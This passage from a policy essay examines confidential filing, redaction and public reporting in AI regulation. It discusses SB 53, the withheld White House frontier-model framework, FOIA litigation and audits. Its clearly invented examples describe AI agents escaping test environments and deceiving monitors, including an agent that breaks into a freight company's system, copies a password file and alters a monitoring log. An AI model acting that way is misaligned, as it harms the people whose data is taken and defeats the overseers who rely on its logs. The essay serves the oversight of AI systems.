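Chemical regulators in most rich countries use common test guidelines. Under an OECD agreement from 1981, a government must accept a safety study from another member country if the laboratory followed those guidelines and the agreed quality standards. Drug companies also file their reports in an international format. These shared methods and formats make publication useful, because a reader who knows the method can compare two products.

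AI evaluators have no equivalent agreement, and their scores depend heavily on how hard they try to elicit a model's abilities. Publishing only the scores would reward developers that didn't try very hard to find dangerous abilities. Silicon Valley Bank similarly improved a result by changing how it was measured. In April 2022, its model showed too much risk from rising interest rates, so the bank changed its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits. This lowered the measured risk without changing the balance sheet, but bank examiners could at least ask to see the old assumptions.

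### Regulators' expertise

All three systems depend on officials who can understand what they receive. Becoming a fully qualified bank examiner takes several years, and the FDA employs chemists who have read hundreds of master files. The regulated companies pay for much of this expertise. Banks pay fees to their regulators, and the FDA charges ingredient suppliers when a generic drug application first relies on their file. AI developers could easily afford similar fees, though a regulator would still have to compete with them for staff.

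An AI regulator gains little from holding a file its staff can't understand. The master file would be the easiest of the three to start with, since officials would be asking a narrow question about one product. Resident examination would be the hardest, because it needs people who can tell which internal documents matter and who will stay independent after a year in the developer's offices.

Some bank examiners have struggled to stand up to the banks they supervise. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner placed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues in 2011 and 2012, and the recordings suggested that some were reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit over her firing. The public could judge the dispute only because she had broken the secrecy around it. Rotating examiners between AI developers would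 reduce the risk of such reluctance, but there are so few developers that each examiner would soon know all their secrets.

### Danger in the results

Neither bank nor drug regulation was built to protect a document that could help someone kill people 20 years later. A leaked bad rating could start a run on a bank, but the rating is harmless once the bank recovers or fails. Drug secrets are valuable to competitors but rarely dangerous.

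Chemical law offers a closer parallel. Thousands of American plants have to tell EPA how far a toxic cloud could spread in a worst-case accident. Neighbours have good reason to read these scenarios, but they could also be useful to a terrorist. In 1999 Congress stopped EPA from putting the scenarios online and had the government open reading rooms instead. Anyone who shows identification can read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month and take notes, but can't make copies.

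The reading rooms let people learn about a nearby plant but make it slow to compile a national list of targets. They would suit AI evidence that is harmful mainly in bulk, such as a catalogue of the ways agents have escaped from test environments, but not a working recipe for a pathogen, because a single visitor could write down the essential details.

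## Checking secrecy claims and informing the public

Confidential filing can fail even if nothing leaks. A developer can mark too much as secret, officials may lack the skill or will to test what they receive, and the public can't tell whether either did its job. Each failure tends to leave signs that outsiders can see without reading the file.

| Failure | Outward sign | Possible innocent explanation |
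|---|---|---|
| The developer claims too much | Whole pages blacked out, the same reason given for unrelated passages, or secrecy for facts that rivals publish | The developer's method really is new |
| Officials can't test the file | No follow-up questions, repeated tests or requests for logs | The developer filed a complete record |
| Officials don't want to test it | Years without a rejected claim or a published fault | There were few filings, or an investigation is still open |
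| The public can't judge either side | The authority's reports would read the same whether nothing happened or nobody looked | The system is new |

Several years of evidence would show how strictly a regulator checks secrecy claims, though no single sign proves much. The US Environmental Protection Agency rejected very few of chemical companies' secrecy claims at first, but far more later. Outsiders know this only because the agency publishes its decisions. SB 53 doesn't require California's authorities to publish comparable figures.

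### Redactions that nobody can contest

Developers can overclaim secrecy most easily in documents they publish themselves. In September 2025, legislators in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois were considering bills that would make developers publish their safety protocols, which describe how they test models and manage catastrophic risks. All four bills let developers redact trade secrets. Hattingh (2025) objected in the Lawfare article *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that none of the drafts included a procedure for checking or contesting a redaction.

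The legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover a failed experiment, or even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular ability. A lawful redaction can therefore make a document useless. For example, if a rival could work out a new testing method from its basic idea, the developer could black out the whole description. A developer can also redact an awkward passage on doubtful grounds and expect no challenge, because usually only a court can settle whether something is a trade secret.

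Hattingh found the safeguards in the drafts weak. Developers had to justify their redactions, but the bills didn't specify what counted as a good enough reason. In every state except California, the attorney general could ask for the unredacted document but didn't have to.

California enacted SB 53 two weeks after the article appeared. The law lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction in the published version and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

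The retention duty is the most useful of these, because it preserves the evidence for a later dispute. The Attorney General could probably subpoena the original and sue if the published document didn't comply. But the developer doesn't have to send the original to anyone, and a researcher who doubts a redaction has no procedure for challenging it, so most of the Lawfare critique still applies to the enacted law.

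Hattingh proposed that developers send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could dispute them. The developer would then get a hearing and could suggest another way to inform the public. Developers couldn't cite trade secrecy to hide information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, but they could still redact it on other grounds, such as public safety.

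Suppose Larkmoor, an invented company, publishes a framework that says, "Before each hacking test, staff confirm that [redacted: trade secret]." The hidden words, "the test network has no outside connection", describe an ordinary precaution. Hiding them mainly protects Larkmoor from readers who might notice after 1 March 2027 that the company had broken its own rule. Under SB 53, the redaction would stand unless the Attorney General happened to investigate, whereas under Hattingh's proposal an official would have read the unredacted sentence before publication.

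Hattingh also warned that delay could make stricter rules harder to pass. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing pesticide data could be a taking if the company had submitted it under an explicit guarantee of secrecy, but not if the company had submitted it after Congress changed the law. In 2002, a federal appeals court went further and blocked a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients, although the state had never promised secrecy. Developers that redact freely for years might make a similar argument, but it would be weaker than the tobacco companies', because legislatures have been debating AI disclosure for most of the time that developers have had safety protocols to disclose.

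### The unpublished White House framework

A redaction at least shows readers where something is missing. The White House has withheld its entire framework for testing frontier models.

President Trump ordered the framework on 2 June 2026 and gave agencies 60 days to write it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the order called for a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework, which the order did not classify. Developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model before anyone else received it. The framework would also give "trusted partners" early access. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the framework on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and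 Nvidia, but had no plans to publish it.

Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from people who attended the briefings. Attendees told Axios that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models caused before their release. The companies in the briefings were largely relying on memory, so even they may disagree about what the framework says.

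Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to say that the company had submitted its Astra model.

The government has said little about why it is withholding the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official as saying that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reported a more substantial reason, which is that national-security tests could contain classified information. An adversary could use the tests to learn which abilities worry American officials, and a developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it. But the order already classified the benchmarks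 and the threshold, so this reason doesn't explain why the rest of the framework has to stay secret.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It said it wasn't seeking the classified benchmarks. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of the records was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.

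Exemption 1 covers classified information. Applying it here is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, though the document may contain some classified passages. Exemption 5 mainly protects internal deliberations and legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that this exemption generally doesn't protect an agency's "working law", meaning the rules it actually applies. The government could reply that a voluntary framework isn't law. Protect Democracy could answer that the document was hardly internal, because officials had already discussed it with companies. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

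It is also debatable how voluntary the framework is. In June a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models within ninety minutes, though the department lifted its controls on 30 June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that other developers took the directive as a threat and that the framework now works like a licensing system. It also warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

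Critics on the right object too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that testing models is meant to build trust, which a secret process can't do. It accepts targeted secrecy for details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the evaluation criteria or the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art". More than two dozen groups from left and right took a similar position in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might withhold some portions but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage.

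Secrecy may also make some companies less likely to cooperate with the government. Companies that officials didn't brief may know too little about the process to volunteer their models, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

### Secret evidence and secret rules

Nearly everything a developer files in confidence is evidence about one model or one incident. The White House framework is a set of rules for many companies, and the case for keeping rules secret is much weaker. Bank regulators, for example, keep examiners' findings secret but publish the rules on how much capital a bank must hold. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* makes the related point that banks' outside auditors have to understand how regulators define a violation.

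An AI authority should publish which models it covers, what dangers it tests for, who decides, how long a review may take, what happens if a model fails and how a developer can appeal. It can keep test questions, hazardous outputs, model weights and agent logs secret. The pass mark is a harder case because a developer who knew it could aim to barely pass. The authority could keep the number secret and let an independent inspector confirm that officials used the same one for every company.

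Suppose officials cleared a model from a fictional company, Vantry, in nine days but held Larkmoor's for 30. If the rules were public, Larkmoor could ask which of them explained the difference, without seeing Vantry's file. If the rules were secret too, Larkmoor couldn't tell whether the delay reflected a careful review or a favour to a rival, or whether its own file was complete.

### Annual reports when only three companies file

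California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later. Both must contain anonymised, aggregated information about incidents that officials have reviewed. New York's will also cover other matters relevant to model safety and include any recommended changes to the law. Both states must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

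The annual reports go to the governor and legislators. Neither law expressly requires publication, but the public-records exemptions for developers' reports don't mention the annual ones, so anyone should be able to request them. California's first may be nearly empty because the state defines an incident so narrowly. Readers couldn't tell from an empty report whether the year had been safe or companies had decided they had nothing to report.

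Aggregation also works badly when few companies file. For example, a state with a broader definition might receive seven reports in 2027 from only three companies, including Ostrey, a third invented developer.

| Invented incidents | Larkmoor | Vantry | Ostrey | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escaped from a test | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent deceived its monitors | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| All incidents | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

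The state publishes only the last column, but Vantry has already announced that it had one escape and no other incidents. Larkmoor subtracts its own figures and Vantry's from the totals and learns that Ostrey had no escapes (4 − 3 − 1) and two cases of deception (3 − 1 − 0). Ostrey can work out Larkmoor's record in the same way. The public can't tell whether Larkmoor or Ostrey had more incidents.

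Hiding every figure with fewer than three contributors would remove the separate totals for escapes and deception, since only two companies contributed to each. But the overall total of seven would remain, so Larkmoor could still calculate that Ostrey had two incidents (7 − 4 − 1). The public would learn even less from the report, and Ostrey's number would still not be protected from its rivals.

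Because there are so few filers, an authority would do better to publish a short account of each serious incident that names the developer and leaves out the protected details. It can safely publish aggregate figures about its own work, such as how many reports it received and questioned, how long the work took, and how many secrecy claims it rejected. Those figures reveal little about any developer and would show whether officials were testing what they received.

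### Public summaries

A public summary gives readers far more information than a total, but the developer usually writes it. The developer can describe at length the tests its model passed and barely mention the one it failed. An authority that holds the confidential report can compare the two and state publicly whether the summary leaves out anything that would change a reader's view of the risk. This might take an official a few days and wouldn't require releasing any protected text, but the official would need to understand the evidence well enough to notice what is missing.

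### Independent auditors

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls. They agreed to have outside auditors assess whether those controls work and a committee of each company's board review the auditors' reports, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

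On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But they have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, so an auditor could start work a month before having agreed standards to audit against. The published terms also don't appear to require that regulators or the public see the audit reports.

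An auditor inside the company can find problems that never reach a regulator's file and can check whether a summary matches the logs, but is less suited to ruling on secrecy claims. The 2025 Illinois and Michigan drafts required a yearly audit that would have covered redactions, but Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a trade secret dispute.

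Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, because companies pay their own auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors. In its 2023 inspections, the board found serious deficiencies in about 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed, though it picks many audits because they look risky. AI auditors will probably need inspectors too. A regulator could choose the auditor from an approved list, bill the developer and receive the report directly.

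### Legislators and inspectors general

Auditing developers won't help if a regulator ignores its files, but legislators can demand the papers, as an Australian senator did after the Medicare breach. Several US senators have written to the administration for details of the White House framework, according to the Center for American Progress. But the administration doesn't have to answer a letter, and a committee controlled by the president's party may not want to embarrass the president.

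Senators have already had to vote without the details of a related programme. In July the government launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share software flaws. It appears to depend on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. According to Protect Democracy, an official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if those protections weren't renewed. In August the Senate voted to extend them to 11 December, although the government hadn't published the clearinghouse's terms of participation.

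An inspector general, who investigates a government department from inside it, is better placed to take time reading secret files. The Commerce and Treasury departments each have one. The other two agencies that Protect Democracy sued, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, belong to the Executive Office of the President, which has none. Inspectors general are also less secure in their jobs than they appear, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. In California, the State Auditor can examine Cal OES, usually when a legislative committee asks. If a law required such a review every two years, with a public report, the review would not depend on a committee's interest.

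### Random checks and expiry dates

Even an authority that can check every filing may not have time to check every redaction. Suppose a developer makes 200 redactions in a report and 20 of them are unjustified. If officials check 20 redactions at random, they have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one unjustified one. If only four of the 200 are unjustified, the chance falls to about 35 per cent.

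Random checks are likely to catch a developer that habitually claims too much secrecy, but they may miss one that hides a single damaging paragraph. Officials should therefore also read every redaction in the passages that support the developer's main safety conclusion. If the random sample turns up an unjustified secrecy claim, the developer could pay for a review of the remaining redactions. California's five-year retention rule would make such checks possible for published documents, but no one is required to carry them out.

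Expiry dates, which chemical law already uses, end secrecy claims even if officials never review them. SB 53 has no such rule for redactions. A developer may delete the unredacted text after five years, so a redacted passage may never become public. Legislators could fix this by requiring the developer to publish the passage or justify the redaction again before deleting the unredacted text. Even a short expiry period is too long for people who need to know promptly, such as those whose data an AI agent has just copied.

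### A public notice for the invented incident

SB 53 doesn't require Larkmoor to tell the public about the break-in, though data-protection laws may require Pellan to notify people whose data the agent copied. As soon as Pellan learns of the breach, it should tell customers to change their passwords, without describing the flaw. The fuller notice below, also invented, would follow once Pellan has repaired the flaw. It names Pellan because customers can't protect themselves without knowing whose system the agent entered.

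| Part of the notice | Invented text | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | On 1 March 2027 an AI agent that Larkmoor was testing escaped and entered Pellan Freight's booking system. It copied booking records and a password file. Larkmoor discovered this on 3 March. | Hour-by-hour account and break-in commands |
| Who is affected | Anyone with a Pellan booking account may be affected. Pellan is writing to each affected customer with a list of the details the agent copied. | The records and the number of them |
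| What to do | Change your Pellan password, and change it anywhere else you used it. Be wary of unexpected messages about shipments. | Nothing |
| Why it happened | A network setting at Larkmoor was wrong. An engineer noticed on 22 February and scheduled a repair, but the test began first. The agent also altered a log that Larkmoor used to monitor it. | The engineer's name, the exact setting and the method of altering the log |
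| What has changed | Larkmoor has corrected the setting and isolated the copied files. Pellan has repaired its booking system. | Technical details of the repairs |
| What is uncertain | Larkmoor has found no sign that anyone outside the company saw the files, but is still checking. | Logs behind that finding |
| Who knows | Larkmoor has reported the incident to authorities in California, New York and the European Union, and to two federal AI centres. | The reports |
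| What this notice omits | It omits the commands, which could help someone attack similar systems, and the test questions, which publication would spoil. Larkmoor will review these omissions by 1 October 2027. | The omitted material |
| Who checked it | No authority has compared this notice with Larkmoor's full report. | Nothing |

Larkmoor's lawyers would probably want to cut the sentence about 22 February, because Pellan could use it in a lawsuit. The date isn't a trade secret and wouldn't help an attacker, but no law clearly requires Larkmoor to publish it. Without that sentence, the notice would contain no false statement but would still leave readers thinking that nobody had known about the fault. Cal OES could spot the omission by comparing the notice with Larkmoor's confidential report, which includes the date.
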